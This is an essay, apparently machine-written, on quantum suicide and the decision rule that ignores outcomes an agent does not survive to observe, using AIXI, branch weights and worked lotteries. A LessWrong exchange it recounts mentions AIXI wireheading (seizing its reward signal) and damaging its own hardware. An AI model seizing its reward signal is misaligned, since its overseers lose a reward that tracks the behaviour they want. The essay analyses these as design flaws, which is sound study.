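# Quantum suicide and self-destructive behaviour in agents that act on what they expect to observe

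## The agent, its reward and worlds that branch

Quantum suicide is a thought experiment from the philosophy of physics about what an observer should expect to see if their survival depends on a quantum event, in a universe where every outcome of that event occurs. In decision theory, it has become an argument about anticipation-based artificial agents, which rank their actions by the observations and rewards they expect to receive. Such an agent receives neither after it is destroyed. If its designer leaves outcomes without observations out of the calculation, the agent has no reason to protect the hardware it runs on, and in some situations it prefers an action that wrecks it. This is a defect in the decision rule, because leaving an outcome out of an average doesn't change how often it happens.

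### Actions, percepts and reward

Reinforcement learning is the part of artificial intelligence that studies agents which learn from a numerical signal of success. In its standard model, the agent and its environment take turns. The agent performs an action, and the environment returns a percept, which consists of an observation (such as a camera image or the position of the pieces on a board) and a number called the reward. The agent chooses each action using only the history, which is all the actions and percepts so far. Its task is to maximise its total reward, and designers choose the reward so that a high total goes with the behaviour they want.

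The agent rarely knows what an action will bring, so it compares actions by their expected reward, which is the sum of each possible outcome's reward multiplied by its probability. Suppose a mining robot can dig in either of two shafts. The first holds ore worth 10 with probability 0.3 and nothing with probability 0.7, so its expected reward is 0.3 × 10 + 0.7 × 0 = 3. The second is certain to hold ore worth 4, so the robot digs there.

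The choice depends on the term 0.7 × 0, even though it adds nothing to the sum. A robot that finds no ore still exists to receive a reward of zero, and the 0.7 stays among the weights, which sum to one. Now suppose that if the first shaft holds no ore, it collapses and crushes the robot. The robot then receives no percept from which to read a reward. The designer of the decision rule must decide what reward to assign to that outcome, or whether to include the outcome at all.

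### AIXI

Much of the argument concerns one idealised agent, AIXI, which Marcus Hutter developed from the late 1990s. Hutter started from Solomonoff induction, Ray Solomonoff's method for predicting how a sequence of symbols will continue. The method considers every program that could have produced the sequence so far, gives more weight to shorter programs, and predicts by a weighted vote. *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (Rathmanner and Hutter, 2011) describes the method as a combination of Bayesian reasoning with algorithmic information theory, which measures an object's complexity by the length of the shortest program that outputs it.

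Hutter's AIXI adds actions and rewards to Solomonoff's predictor, which only observes. *Embedded Agency* (2019) describes AIXI as having a probability distribution over all computable environments and choosing actions that lead to a high expected reward under that distribution. Because future reward counts too, AIXI may also explore, taking an action in order to learn from it.

The formula has two parts. Write *a* for an action, *e* for a percept, *r* for the reward inside that percept, and ν for one candidate environment. The probability of a series of percepts, given a series of actions, is then

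ξ(e₁…eₜ | a₁…aₜ) = Σ_ν 2^(−K(ν)) · ν(e₁…eₜ | a₁…aₜ)

The last factor is the probability that environment ν gives to those percepts if the agent takes those actions. K(ν) is the length, in bits, of the shortest program that computes ν, so each additional bit halves the simplicity weight 2^(−K(ν)). The sign Σ_ν adds up the contributions of all candidate environments, and ξ is the resulting mixture.

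After a history *h*, AIXI takes the action *a* for which the following sum is largest:

Σₑ ξ(e | h, a) · [ r + V(h, a, e) ]

This is the mining robot's expected reward with more terms to track. ξ(e | h, a) is the probability that *e* is the next percept, which equals the mixture's probability for the longer series divided by its probability for the shorter one. V(h, a, e) is the largest expected reward that AIXI can still collect afterwards. The same rule gives this value when applied to the history with *a* and *e* appended, and so on up to some last step. In *On the computability of Solomonoff induction and AIXI* (Leike and Hutter, 2017), the agent maximises discounted reward, which counts for less the later it arrives.

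AIXI sums over infinitely many environments, but two are enough to show the mechanism. Let A take 3 bits to describe and B take 5. Their weights are 1/8 and 1/32, or 80 and 20 per cent after normalisation. Pulling a lever gives a reward of 10 if A is the true environment and nothing if B is, while pressing a button gives 6 in either case. For a single step, pulling the lever has an expected reward of 8, so the agent would choose it. Before acting, however, the agent receives a percept that had probability 1/4 under A and 1 under B. The weight of A falls to 1/8 × 1/4 = 1/32, equal to that of B. The lever's expected reward is now 5, so the agent presses the button.

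The program lengths in this example are arbitrary, and that is a real difficulty. A program's length depends on the universal machine that runs it, which is in effect the programming language. The choice of machine changes the bounds for Solomonoff induction only by a constant, but nobody knows of such a theorem for AIXI. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, discuss cases in which an unlucky or adversarial choice makes the agent misbehave drastically. So a claim that AIXI would protect or dismantle its body is incomplete without the weights for which it holds.

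AIXI is also uncomputable, meaning that no program can carry out its calculation exactly. *Embedded Agency* contrasts this with AIXI's candidate environments, which are all computable. None of them can therefore contain AIXI. The agent is outside the world and interacts with it only through actions and percepts. The mixture can represent the agent's death only as an end to its percepts, where the probabilities of the possible next percepts sum to less than one.

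### Branches, and other ways of being many

Quantum mechanics assigns each possible result of a measurement a complex number called its amplitude. Under the Born rule, the probability of a result is the square of its amplitude's magnitude. If the possible results for an atom's spin are "up" and "down", with amplitudes 0.6 and 0.8, their probabilities are 0.36 and 0.64.

According to the many-worlds interpretation, which Hugh Everett proposed in 1957, both results occur. The measuring device interacts with the atom, and the observer interacts with the device by reading it. The wave function, the mathematical object that holds all the amplitudes, then has one component in which the device shows "up" and the observer sees "up", and another in which the device shows "down" and the observer sees "down". Both components persist, with no noticeable effect on each other. Each is called a branch,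 and its squared amplitude is its branch weight.

Branch weights enter an expected reward exactly as probabilities do. If the agent receives a reward of 10 in the "up" branch and 5 in the "down" branch, its expected reward is 0.36 × 10 + 0.64 × 5 = 6.8, the same as if it treated the result as ordinary chance. So as long as every branch contains a percept, an agent that weights branches this way can choose its actions without deciding whether Everett's interpretation is correct. The weights don't come from counting branches. The example has two branches, but neither has a weight of one half, and physicists have no agreed way to count the branches in realistic cases.

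Physicists dispute the many-worlds interpretation. On the Copenhagen view a measurement has one result, and the same is true in Bohmian mechanics, where particles always have definite positions. Those who accept many worlds still argue over what it means to give a probability to something that certainly happens in some branch, and over whether anyone has derived the Born rule from the rest of the theory. They also disagree about whether the observer should expect to survive. *The Costs of Rejecting Quantum Immortality* lists Sean Carroll, David Papineau and David Wallace among those who hold that the observer's situation is like living in a single universe governed by chance. On that view, branching gives the observer no reason to expect survival.

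An agent can have many instances, or running copies of its decision procedure, even without quantum mechanics. An operator can create three instances by starting the same program on three servers. If the universe is large enough, any finite arrangement of matter, including the agent's computer, may also recur somewhere very far away. In *MWI, copies and probability*, a discussion on LessWrong, a web forum about rationality and artificial intelligence, one participant saw no morally relevant difference between a copy in another branch and a copy elsewhere in space. A list of options in the discussion also included the possibility that people don't value copies in other branches for their own sake, and only anticipate becoming them.

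Quantum branching differs from copying an agent in how rewards add up. Quantum theory gives the branches that follow a measurement weights that sum to one. When the operator starts a second server, no physical law divides a fixed quantity between the two machines. Whether the second instance should double the reward, halve each share or change nothing depends on how one defines the agent's goal.

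### World-programs

AIXI's candidate environments take the agent's actions as input and output its percepts. This format presupposes that the agent is present, so one cannot ask within it whether the agent is there. A world-program takes no input, and its run is the whole history of a possible world, including any agents in it.

A world-program might simulate particles from a fixed starting arrangement. The simulated matter may include a computer that executes the agent's decision procedure. That computer holds an instance of the agent, and so would a computer built on different principles if it executed the same procedure. Nothing in the program is labelled "reward", so to learn what the agent received, a theorist must first find its instances in the history and then work out what each one received. One world-program may contain no instances, another may contain one that runs for an hour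 and stops, and a third may contain thousands with different percepts and rewards. A program that computed an evolving wave function would include all the branches in one run, so the question about branches and the question about copied software take the same form.

### The exchange of 2011

The link between AIXI and quantum suicide came up in a discussion about prediction. A LessWrong post, *Solomonoff Induction, by Shane Legg*, had recommended Legg's introduction to the subject and defended the claim that no computable human can beat Solomonoff induction by more than a constant, even in an uncomputable universe, if each prediction scores the logarithm of the probability it gave to the actual result. A follow-up of 23 February 2011 described a different game, in which each player must call 0 or 1 outright and the next digit is always the opposite of Solomonoff induction's call. Solomonoff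 induction then loses steadily, while a human who calls the same digit every time can avoid steady losses if it is the right digit.

One commenter answered that AIXI has serious weaknesses even in computable universes. Solomonoff induction, as AIXI uses it, looks for ways that reward depends on one particular action symbol. If a world contains several instances of the agent with the same percepts so far, it counts that world several times. The commenter wanted somebody to write up a better AIXI based on updateless decision theory, in which an agent fixes one policy for all situations in advance instead of first updating on what it has observed.

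Another participant thought AIXI had worse problems than this. The participant saw a more than 99 per cent chance that the agent would wirehead, meaning seize control of its own reward signal, and a more than 99 per cent chance that, if it did not, it "disassembles itself with its mining claws". Neither figure came from a calculation. The joke drew on a serious complaint that AIXI has no model of itself, and so would damage its body because it does not know that it has one. *Anvil Problem*, an Alignment Forum wiki page about this gap, cites a comment that Eliezer Yudkowsky made in March 2008.

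The first commenter gave a different explanation, replying that wireheading was simply what reinforcement learners are built to do. An agent like AIXI would use the claws to hurt its own hardware "because anticipation admits quantum suicide", which the commenter considered in part the same problem as the reliance on particular action symbols. The remark is only half a sentence long and comes without a derivation. If it is right, teaching the agent about its body would not be enough. An agent whose rule depends only on future observations may know that the claws will destroy it and still have no reason not to use them.

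The reply added that, even for an agent with better information, it is hard to say what the reward is and how to count worlds when some include an instance with the given observations and others do not. The commenter proposed counting a world-program only if its history depends on the output of the agent's procedure, whatever hardware the procedure runs on. The other participant wondered how an uncomputable agent could find itself inside a computable universe, and was told that AIXI should serve as a standard for the right action, which real agents can only approximate. The discussion then turned to how to value a world in which several instances follow one strategy but observe different things and collect different rewards. The last suggestion was that this might be where "the notion of reinforcement learning breaks".

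Two questions remained open: what an agent should expect when some outcomes of its action contain no percept for it, and what it should count when one world has no instance of it and another has a thousand.

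## The quantum suicide argument, premise by premise

Philosophers of physics were debating outcomes that nobody survives to observe long before the 2011 LessWrong discussion. In their version, a quantum event has two outcomes of equal branch weight. A person dies instantly in one and is unharmed in the other. Under the many-worlds interpretation, the person is then alive in one branch and dead in the other. The conclusion of the quantum suicide argument is that this person should be certain of surviving and can ignore the risk. Quantum immortality extends this conclusion to every cause of death.

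Max Tegmark, the physicist who did most to publicise the argument, no longer accepts it. By 2014 he held that the person should expect only the ordinary chance of survival. Identifying the faulty premise still matters, because a designer can write the same mistake into an agent's decision rule.

### Where the argument came from

Some accounts trace the argument to Hugh Everett, but the evidence is thin. *Many-Worlds Interpretations Can Not Imply 'Quantum Immortality'* (Mallah, 2009) cites a biographical sketch by Eugene Shikhovtsev for the claim that Everett privately believed in his own immortality, possibly as early as 1957. Peter Byrne, another biographer, thinks this is unlikely. *Quantum Immortality and Non-Classical Logic* (2020) notes that Everett never formally defined the thought experiment.

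Euan Squires's book *The Mystery of the Quantum World* (1986) may contain the first published version of the argument. Hans Moravec described another in *Mind Children* (1988), although some histories date his version to 1987. Bruno Marchal presented his own at a French colloquium in 1988.

*The Interpretation of Quantum Mechanics* (Tegmark 1997, published in a journal in 1998) gives the best-known account. Tegmark wanted an experiment that could distinguish many worlds from interpretations in which the wave function collapses to a single result. He imagined an observer who first watches a series of harmless quantum events, which look random, as all the interpretations predict. Ten more events follow, each with two equally likely outcomes, one of which kills the observer. If the wave function collapses, the chance of surviving all ten is 1 in 1,024. Tegmark claimed that under many worlds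 the observer would be certain to perceive surviving, and could then reject collapse with about 99.9 per cent confidence. He added that in almost all the branches, the observer's assistant has seen the observer die.

The philosopher David Lewis had reached a similar view by about 1960 without any quantum mechanics. The University of Manchester's *David Lewis and Science Fiction* prints a 1998 draft in which he recalled a story about a company that claims to transport its customers but actually makes a copy at the destination and kills the original. Lewis thought the customer should anticipate the copy's experiences, because the original would not have any.

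### The four premises

The argument needs four premises:

1. Every possible outcome of the quantum event occurs in some branch.
2. In the branches where the person is dead, they experience nothing.
3. The person should anticipate only experiences that they will have, and should rescale the weights of the branches containing those experiences so that they sum to one.
4. The person should choose by what they anticipate.

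The first two premises imply that all the person's later experiences are in the surviving branch. The third implies that the person should be certain of surviving, even though that branch has a weight of only one half, and the fourth implies that someone certain of surviving should be indifferent to the risk. The size of the risk makes no difference, since the person should be just as certain if the surviving branch had a weight of one in a million. An agent built on this reasoning ranks its actions by their survival-conditional value, the reward it expects given that it survives.

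### Does every outcome occur?

Anyone who thinks that a measurement has only one result can reject the first premise. Many physicists held that view when Tegmark wrote. In an informal poll at a 1997 workshop, many worlds received 8 votes out of 48 and the Copenhagen interpretation 13, with 18 undecided or in favour of something else. The dispute continues. Adlam and Barandes (2026), in *Against Many Worlds*, examine the possible ways of deriving the Born rule from the interpretation and conclude that, for structural reasons, none can succeed. If they are right, many worlds cannot account for the probabilities that experiments confirm, and the first premise loses its support.

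David Lewis also thought that many worlds had a problem with probability. He saw the rule that we should match our expectations to branch weights as an extra principle, which nobody could derive from the familiar rule that we should match them to chances. David Papineau found this puzzling, because a believer in many worlds replaces the old principle with the new one, and nobody has a deeper justification for the old one either. In *David Lewis and Schrödinger’s Cat* (2004), Papineau argues that many worlds accounts for probability rather better than orthodox views do.

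Someone who rejects many worlds still faces the underlying question, because a large enough universe would also contain copies of them. In Mallah's example, identical people on countless Earth-like planets face the same risk, and half of them die.

The first premise also doesn't lead to indifference on its own. In Larry Niven's story *All the Myriad Ways* (1968), characters stop caring what happens to them because every alternative also happens to some version of them. Lewis rejected that inference even though he accepted the argument for certain survival. That argument depends on treating death differently from other bad outcomes.

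### Is there nothing to experience in the other branches?

The second premise requires a clean boundary between a person who is fully conscious and no person at all. Bruce (2004), in *Schrödinger's Rabbits*, quotes three conditions that Tegmark set for the thought experiment. The event must be quantum, so that both outcomes really occur. Death must come before the person can become aware of the outcome. The event must also be virtually certain to kill the person in the bad branch, rather than injure them. Tegmark pointed out that most accidents and common causes of death do not satisfy all three conditions.

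Bruce doubts that the first condition excludes much, because chaotic systems quickly amplify tiny quantum differences into visible ones. He agrees with the third, which is hard to meet. In his example, the branches in which a person survives unharmed have a total weight of 1 in 100 million, and in 1 per cent of the rest the person survives with serious injuries. The branches with injured survivors then have about a million times the weight of those with unharmed ones, so a person who believed every premise of the argument should still expect to be badly hurt.

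The second condition excludes any interval in which a doomed person is still conscious. Mallah considers a version in which the dying copies live on for several minutes, which would clearly harm them. Making the deaths instantaneous spares them those minutes, but the survivors are physically the same in both cases and gain nothing from the deaths. The philosopher Charles Sebens applied a similar test in 2015. If any time passes between the branching and the death, even too little for a thought, several copies exist and only one will live, so none of them has reason to be sure of surviving.

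Ordinary dying is gradual as well as slow. Tegmark argued that awareness fades through a continuum of states, so a person can enter a branch where they are slightly less conscious, then one where they are less conscious still. David Wallace, a philosopher of physics who defends many worlds, made the same point about space, arguing that consciousness belongs to large groups of neurons and that a smaller group can continue after the rest has stopped. In *Cosmological Koans* (2019), the cosmologist Anthony Aguirre noted that if consciousness were all or nothing, the argument would imply that nobody should ever expect to fall asleep or go under an anaesthetic.

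Mallah thinks this reply is correct about dying but concedes too much. A faded mind in one branch has no effect on the others. As the risks of a life accumulate, the fully conscious branches lose weight, and they would lose just as much if every death were sudden.

On a more radical form of the second premise, every branch contains a mind. On some versions of the related many-minds interpretation, the wave function divides into definite alternatives only where a mind experiences one of them. The fatal branch would then not exist, so there would be nothing to leave out. In *Why you don’t want to get in the box with Schrödinger’s cat*, Papineau agrees that the argument would work on that assumption. But he sees no reason to accept the assumption, because physical processes can separate the branches whether or not anyone observes them.

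### Should the survivors' weights be rescaled?

Most of the philosophical dispute concerns the third premise. David Lewis defended it in *How Many Lives Has Schrödinger's Cat?*, a lecture he gave in June 2001 that was published in 2004, after his death. He argued that there is no experience of being dead, so nobody should expect it to any degree. He concluded that someone who will live in some branches and die in others should divide their expectations among only the branches where they live.

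Lewis found the consequence terrible. Rescaling keeps the proportions among the surviving branches, and in most of them the person is injured, because a freak event that barely prevents a death is far more probable than one that leaves the person unhurt. The injuries accumulate each time this happens. Lewis concluded that, if there are no collapses, a person should mostly expect "cumulative deterioration that stops just short of death". By Papineau's account, Lewis took this as a reason to wish the theory false but recognised that it was no reason to believe it false.

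Others have tried to make the prospect less frightening. Bruce reports that the physicist David Deutsch did not fear it, because most very long lives would come from medical progress and would be reasonably healthy. Bruce was not reassured, since medical progress elsewhere does not help someone who has just had an accident. *Why We Shouldn’t Pity Schrödinger’s Kitty* (2019) instead locates Lewis's mistake in individuation, or which future person counts as the same one. But the fear depends on the rescaling. Without it, the branches in which someone lingers on despite the odds have as little weight as other very unlikely outcomes, and give no more cause for dread.

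Papineau calls the rescaling premature. After the event, the survivor should be certain of having survived. Before it, half the branch weight leads to death, so the person should assign survival a probability of one half. Similarly, a lottery winner is certain of having won but was not certain before the draw.

Mallah explains the mistake with two quantities that people easily confuse. Measure is the amount of consciousness that has a certain experience, and he takes it to be proportional to branch weight. Effective probability is that measure divided by the total measure of all the experiences under comparison. For two outcomes of equal weight, "up" and "down", they compare as follows:

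| | Harmless measurement | "Down" is fatal |
|---|---|---|
| Total measure before | 1 | 1 |
| Measure that sees "up" | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Measure that sees "down" | 1/2 | 0 |
| Total measure after | 1 | 1/2 |
| Effective probability of "up" afterwards | 1/2 | 1 |

The effective probability rises to one because the total measure has fallen. The measure of observers who see "up" is one half in both columns. For the quantum suicide argument to work, the lost half would have to move into the surviving branch, and Mallah sees no physical way for this to happen, since events in one branch do not influence another. He makes the same objection to Paul Tappenden, a philosopher who had replied to Papineau that a person's expectations might differ from branch weights when their life is at stake.

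Sean Carroll, a physicist who defends many worlds, begins by noting that many people find the prospect of sudden oblivion upsetting in itself. The branch that ends in oblivion is as real as the one in which the person survives. After the split the two successors are different people, so survival in one branch doesn't compensate the person who dies in the other. Similarly, someone who loses a dollar in one branch has no reason to be glad that a successor in another has won a million.

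Wallace extends Lewis's reasoning to a single universe governed by chance. If the absence of an experience of death were a reason not to expect death, it would be just as good a reason there, where hardly anyone accepts it. An immortalist, someone who accepts the argument for certain survival, can answer that only many worlds guarantees a survivor. Wallace grants that his objections do not conclusively refute the argument, because death is philosophically complicated.

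*Expecting Immortality* (2007), a blog post about Lewis's lecture, replies more briefly that someone can have a negative expectation, in the sense of not positively expecting any further experiences. On this view, a person who faces two equal branches and survives only in the first doesn't need an experience of death for the second half of their expectation. They can leave that half blank rather than move it to the first branch.

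### Anticipation and care

Someone who accepted the rescaling would still need the fourth premise before acting on it. Papineau's counterexample is that he might want his secret garden to flourish after his death, although he knows that no conscious being will enjoy it. That wish is not irrational, so people can reasonably choose between outcomes they will never experience. He adds that decisions depend on comparisons. If an outcome is valuable because it contains a person's future experiences, an outcome without them is worth less, whatever number the person assigns to being dead.

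What, then, do branch weights contribute to a decision? Before the event, a person who knows the physics has nothing left to be uncertain about, since both branches are sure to occur. The philosopher Hilary Greaves (2004) drew on this to treat weights as a measure of how much the person cares about what happens in each branch. Mallah builds on her work and writes the total value of a choice as

U = Σᵢ Σₚ mᵢₚ · qᵢₚ

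Here *i* runs over the branches and *p* over the people (and animals) in them. mᵢₚ is the measure of person *p* in branch *i*, and qᵢₚ is the value of one unit of that person's life there to whoever is choosing. Suppose someone values their present life at 10 and would value it at 12 after accepting a bribe to face a fatal event of weight one half. If they count only their own life, refusing is worth 1 × 10 = 10 and accepting is worth ½ × 12 = 6. Rescaling the surviving branch's weight to 1 would make accepting worth 12 and reverse the decision.

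Lev Vaidman, a physicist who defends many worlds, reached the same practical conclusion in 2001, arguing that the large measure of the worlds with dead successors is a good reason to refuse. Deutsch has pointed out that quantum theory doesn't itself imply that people should ignore the histories in which they are absent. That is an additional assumption, and he guesses it is false.

The sum over *p* also includes everyone else. In the branches where a person dies, their family and friends live on without them. After Tegmark's ten events, those branches hold 1,023/1,024 of the weight. When the philosopher Peter J. Lewis set out the argument in 2000 as an objection to the many-minds interpretation, he had to stipulate that the person did not care about the suffering of those who might mourn.

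Bruce finds the grief of those left behind disturbingly weak as the only objection, because it gives no answer to someone without dependents. He extends the argument to a case with no mourners, in which an arrangement painlessly ends all life on Earth as soon as one person becomes unhappy. By the argument's reasoning, this would guarantee everyone lasting bliss. Mallah adds that the same premises would excuse killing a poor man on the grounds that he would find himself better off in another branch. Mallah published his rebuttal because he feared that belief in the argument would lead to deaths.

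Mallah does not claim that rationality requires people to care about branches in exact proportion to their weight. He reports that the believers he had spoken to wanted more measure and did not realise that they would lose any, which is informal evidence at best. Wallace derives the proportion from axioms about rational preference, but other philosophers dispute them. Tim Maudlin gives the example of a student who wants to study both physics and history full-time, and lets a quantum coin decide so that each subject gets a branch. The student cares about the whole set of branches in a way that the axioms do not capture. The reply, in Carroll's spirit, is that each successor still misses one of the subjects.

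### Survival as evidence

The prospective question is whether to expect survival. Tegmark's 99.9 per cent concerns the retrospective question of whether someone who has survived may treat this as evidence for many worlds. AIXI faces a version of this retrospective question whenever it updates on still being there. The two questions can have different answers, since a survivor might learn something about physics without gaining any reason to take the risk again.

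Papineau rejects the retrospective use too. Many worlds guarantees that somebody survives, but the survivor has learned something more specific, "I am the one who survived", and Papineau thinks this is no more probable under many worlds than under any other interpretation.

Mallah reaches the same answer by counting. Suppose that 200 people in a population of 10 billion each face a fatal event of weight one half. If each event has a single result, about 100 of them survive. If many worlds is true, half of their total measure remains. Either way, the effective probability of having a survivor's experience is about 100 in 10 billion, so having that experience favours neither theory.

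Some arguments for many universes look similar but pass Mallah's test. The constants of physics appear to lie in a narrow range that permits life. If there is only one universe, and its constants had a tiny chance of falling in that range, then the chance that anyone would exist was tiny too. If there are enough universes with varied constants, somebody is almost certain to exist, and can only be in a universe that permits life. So the probability that there are any observers differs between the two theories. Baxter (2026), in *Does the Actuality of Life Favor Many Actual Histories?*, argues this way from the existence of life to many histories, and names Everett's theory as a natural candidate.

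Mallah allows one exception to his result. Survival against great odds would count in favour of many worlds if the survivor were the only observer who had ever existed and lived for a long time afterwards. Even then, trying again would halve the remaining measure.

### What rejecting the argument costs

In *The Costs of Rejecting Quantum Immortality*, a September 2025 preprint, Mark William O'Brien accepts that the argument can be rejected but thinks that doing so has drawbacks. His target is the austere Everettian, who believes in the wave function and as little else as possible. He considers idealised cases, with no delay between branching and death.

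He names two problems with the retrospective use, the first of them methodological. Papineau's reasoning matches an objection by the philosopher Roger White, who holds that the existence of many universes can explain why some universe permits life but not why this one does. So anyone who relies on Papineau's argument must also give up using many universes to explain the physical constants, an explanation that Carroll, Wallace and Papineau have all treated as viable.

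The second problem is metaphysical and depends on what "I" means after a split. On the view that O'Brien associates with Derek Parfit, the successors are psychologically continuous with the original person, but there is no fact about which one really is that person. Only one successor remains after the fatal event, and for that successor "I am the survivor" is a tautology. The statement is informative only if, as David Lewis held, two exactly similar people existed all along and one of them was always going to die. This requires a fact about identity that no observation could reveal, which austere Everettians do not want.

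Mallah's counting avoids both problems. It compares shares of all observers under each theory without having to settle who anyone really is, and it leaves the explanation of the constants intact. But it assumes that people should reason as if they were typical observers, which philosophers also dispute.

For the prospective use, O'Brien argues that rescaling does not break the Born rule, because "What should I expect?" can be a question about what will happen or about which futures the person will find themselves in. The second question is conditional on there being a successor. He compares it with asking what home one could give a child if one had one, where the childless futures are irrelevant. The comparison also shows the limits of a conditional answer. A person can't work out the weight of survival from knowing that every survivor will be alive, just as they can't work out how likely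 they are to have a child from knowing that the child would have a good home. They need that weight to compare a safe choice with a dangerous one.

O'Brien replies that people still have to decide which outcomes to value. In his view, anyone who says that rationality forbids caring only about the branches one survives in must either adopt David Lewis's account of identity or add an axiom about which preferences are rational. On Lewis's account, a person has a real chance, before the event, of already being the one who will die. Adding the axiom amounts to believing in objective facts about value. Without one of these, he thinks, there is no fact about what to expect.

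A defender of branch weight can accept that last option. As Mallah says, no utility function is correct or incorrect, and most people want more life for themselves and for others. Those wants give someone a reason to refuse the risk that does not depend on essential identity or a new axiom. But the defender must then concede that an agent that cares only about the branches where it survives is not irrational, and the designer of an artificial agent decides what it cares about.

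O'Brien uses a story to argue that the immortalist attitude suits people better. Decades from now, humanity depends on a new kind of fusion reactor. Physicists then discover that the reactors should have been triggering vacuum decay, and should do so again within five minutes. Vacuum decay is a collapse of space into a lower energy state, which would destroy everyone instantly. Yet the reactors have run for more than twenty years. The survivors conclude that many worlds is true, and their terror fades as they get used to the situation. Most come to accept that they should expect to go on surviving, and nobody turns the reactors off.

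The story comes close to Mallah's exception, since the decay would have killed every observer within reach. A defender of branch weight could therefore agree with the survivors about physics and still want to shut the reactors down, because every further hour destroys almost all the remaining weight. O'Brien grants that most successors of the people in the story are dead and have no preferences, so the change of mind he describes happens only among the survivors. Bruce gives a natural example of how misleading a record of survival can be. Every ancestor of a sturgeon larva, going back millions of years, survived long enough to breed, yet most larvae live for only a few hours.

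## Choosing by what the survivors will observe

Two formulas capture the choice between counting an agent's death in the average and leaving it out. Let R be the reward in a given outcome, or the reward the agent would have received there if it had lived. Let S be 1 if the agent survives and 0 if it doesn't. With E for an expected value and P(S) for the probability of survival, the two rules are

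survival-conditional value = E[R·S] / P(S)

unconditional value = E[R·S]

Multiplying by S sets the reward to zero in every outcome where the agent dies. In the unconditional value, those outcomes still count towards the total weight of one but contribute nothing, like the empty shaft in the mining robot example. Dividing by P(S) removes their weight too and scales up the weights of the other outcomes. This step is the mathematical form of the third premise of the quantum suicide argument.

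The unconditional value depends on the figure assigned to death. Suppose a safe action gives a reward of 1 and a risky one gives 3 with an even chance of death. If death counts as zero, the unconditional values are 1 and 1.5, so the agent takes the risk. If the designer adds 5 to every reward but leaves death at zero, the values become 6 and 4, and the agent plays safe. The survival-conditional values rise from 1 and 3 to 6 and 8, so an agent using them takes the risk in both cases. Nutz and Zhang (2019), in *Conditional Optimal Stopping*, study the conditional rule partly because the classical approach doesn't let someone not care what happens after they die, and any payoff a modeller assigns to death may be hard to justify. For AIXI, zero has a more definite meaning. *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Martin, Everitt and Hutter, 2016) proves that, for an agent that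 maximises value, a death state with zero reward is equivalent to an end of its percepts.

### How the conditional rule treats risk

If survival is independent of the reward, E[R·S] equals E[R] × P(S), and dividing by P(S) leaves E[R], so the risk of death doesn't affect the result. An action with a reward of 5 has a survival-conditional value of 5 whether the chance of death is 1 per cent or 99 per cent, while its unconditional value falls from 4.95 to 0.05. An agent that follows the conditional rule would accept the 99 per cent risk to get a reward of 5.01 instead of 5.

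When danger and reward are connected, the survival-conditional value is

E[R] + Cov(R, S) / P(S)

The covariance Cov(R, S) is positive if the agent tends to survive in the better outcomes and negative if it tends to survive in the worse ones. Take three equally likely outcomes with rewards of 2, 6 and 10, which average 6. If the agent dies in the outcome worth 2, the average over the other two is 8. If it dies in the outcome worth 10, the average is 4. So the agent avoids dangers that threaten its best outcomes and welcomes those that threaten its worst. The unconditional value, which counts death as 0, falls in both cases, to about 5.3 and 2.7.

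If death is certain, the survival-conditional value is zero divided by zero, which is undefined. An action with a one in a billion chance of survival still gets the full value of its reward, so the value doesn't fall as survival becomes less likely, and the rule fails only when the chance is exactly zero. Nutz and Zhang handle this by restricting their agent to plans that leave some chance of survival. The agent must stop if continuing would be certain to kill it.

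### Ordinary chance is enough

Branches don't appear in either formula. Nutz and Zhang's examples are a person who cares only about financial outcomes they live to see and a company that cares only about outcomes in which it is still solvent. Their work follows lectures at the Collège de France in November 2016, in which the mathematician Pierre-Louis Lions proposed a problem where someone steers a random process and counts the penalty at each moment only over the paths that have stayed inside a given region until then. *Mimicking and Conditional Control with Hard Killing* (Carmona and Lacker, 2024) says this problem doesn't fit the usual categories of control theory and needs new ideas. *Conditional McKean-Vlasov control* (2025) treats the version in which particles vanish as soon as they leave the region, and notes a connection with systemic risk.

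Conditional averages also have ordinary uses. Baier, Klein and colleagues (2017), in *Maximizing the Conditional Expected Reward for Reaching the Goal*, list questions such as how much repairs could cost if a certain failure occurs, or how long a program could run if it eventually stops. An engineer who asks about repair costs after a failure wants to know only about those cases, and can look up the probability of failure separately. Such an average becomes a problem when an agent uses it to choose between actions that change the probability of the condition.

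The many-worlds interpretation doesn't change the formulas, since branch weights enter them in the same way as probabilities. But it gives a reason to find the conditional rule sensible, because the surviving branch is certain to exist and somebody in it receives the reward. If there is only one world, an agent that accepts a 99 per cent risk of death for a reward of 5.01 will probably die.

### A lottery and a device

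Suppose a lottery pays the agent 1 with probability 0.01 and 0.1 otherwise. The agent also has a device that can destroy its hardware after a losing draw, before the agent observes the result. If it leaves the device off, it always survives, so its survival-conditional and unconditional values are both 0.01 × 1 + 0.99 × 0.1 = 0.109. If it uses the device, it survives only when it wins, so its survival-conditional value is 0.01 / 0.01 = 1 and its unconditional value is 0.01.

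An agent that follows the conditional rule would give up as much as 0.89 of the prize to have the device installed. But the device leaves the agent's chance of winning at 1 per cent and only removes the reward of 0.1 from the other 99 per cent of outcomes.

*Quantum suicide what worlds count* (2012), a post on Jeff Kaufman's blog, illustrates the mistake by comparing two lotteries. In the first, two strangers put equal sums into a pot, a random quantum event kills one of them, and the other takes the money. The second is the same except that the loser lives. Kaufman argues that a participant should prefer the deadly version only if they would rather be dead than lose the money. Likewise, the device in the agent's lottery is worth having only if a reward of 0.1 is worse than death.

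Now let the device fail in 0.1 per cent of losses, leaving the agent to run on damaged hardware with a reward of −10. These failures have a total weight of 0.99 × 0.001 = 0.00099, so the survival-conditional value is

(0.01 × 1 − 0.00099 × 10) / (0.01 + 0.00099) ≈ 0.009

| | Survival-conditional value | Unconditional value |
|---|---|---|
| Device off | 0.109 | 0.109 |
| Device on, never fails | 1 | 0.01 |
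| Device on, fails in 0.1% of losses | 0.009 | 0.0001 |

The agent now leaves the device off. The failure happens in about one draw in a thousand, but one survivor in eleven has experienced it, because the device has killed nearly everyone else, which removes them from the agent's average. Bruce's injured survivors greatly outnumbered the unharmed ones for the same reason.

The two choices are equally good when the device fails in about 0.09 per cent of losses. At 0.08 per cent the agent uses the device, and at 0.1 per cent it doesn't, although its chance of survival if it used the device would differ by only 0.0002. The threshold also falls as the odds of winning fall. If the chance of the prize were one in a million, the agent would use the device only if it failed in fewer than about one loss in 11 million. So an unreliable device can deter such an agent, but only because the agent might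 survive damaged. It doesn't object to being completely destroyed, and would pay to make the device more reliable.

### One step at a time, or the whole run

The lottery takes only one step. In a longer run, there are two ways to exclude death, and they can give different results. Whole-run conditioning discards every complete history in which the agent dies before the end and rescales the probabilities of the rest. In stepwise rescaling, the agent scales up the probabilities of the possible next percepts after each action so that they sum to one. Solomonoff normalisation works this way.

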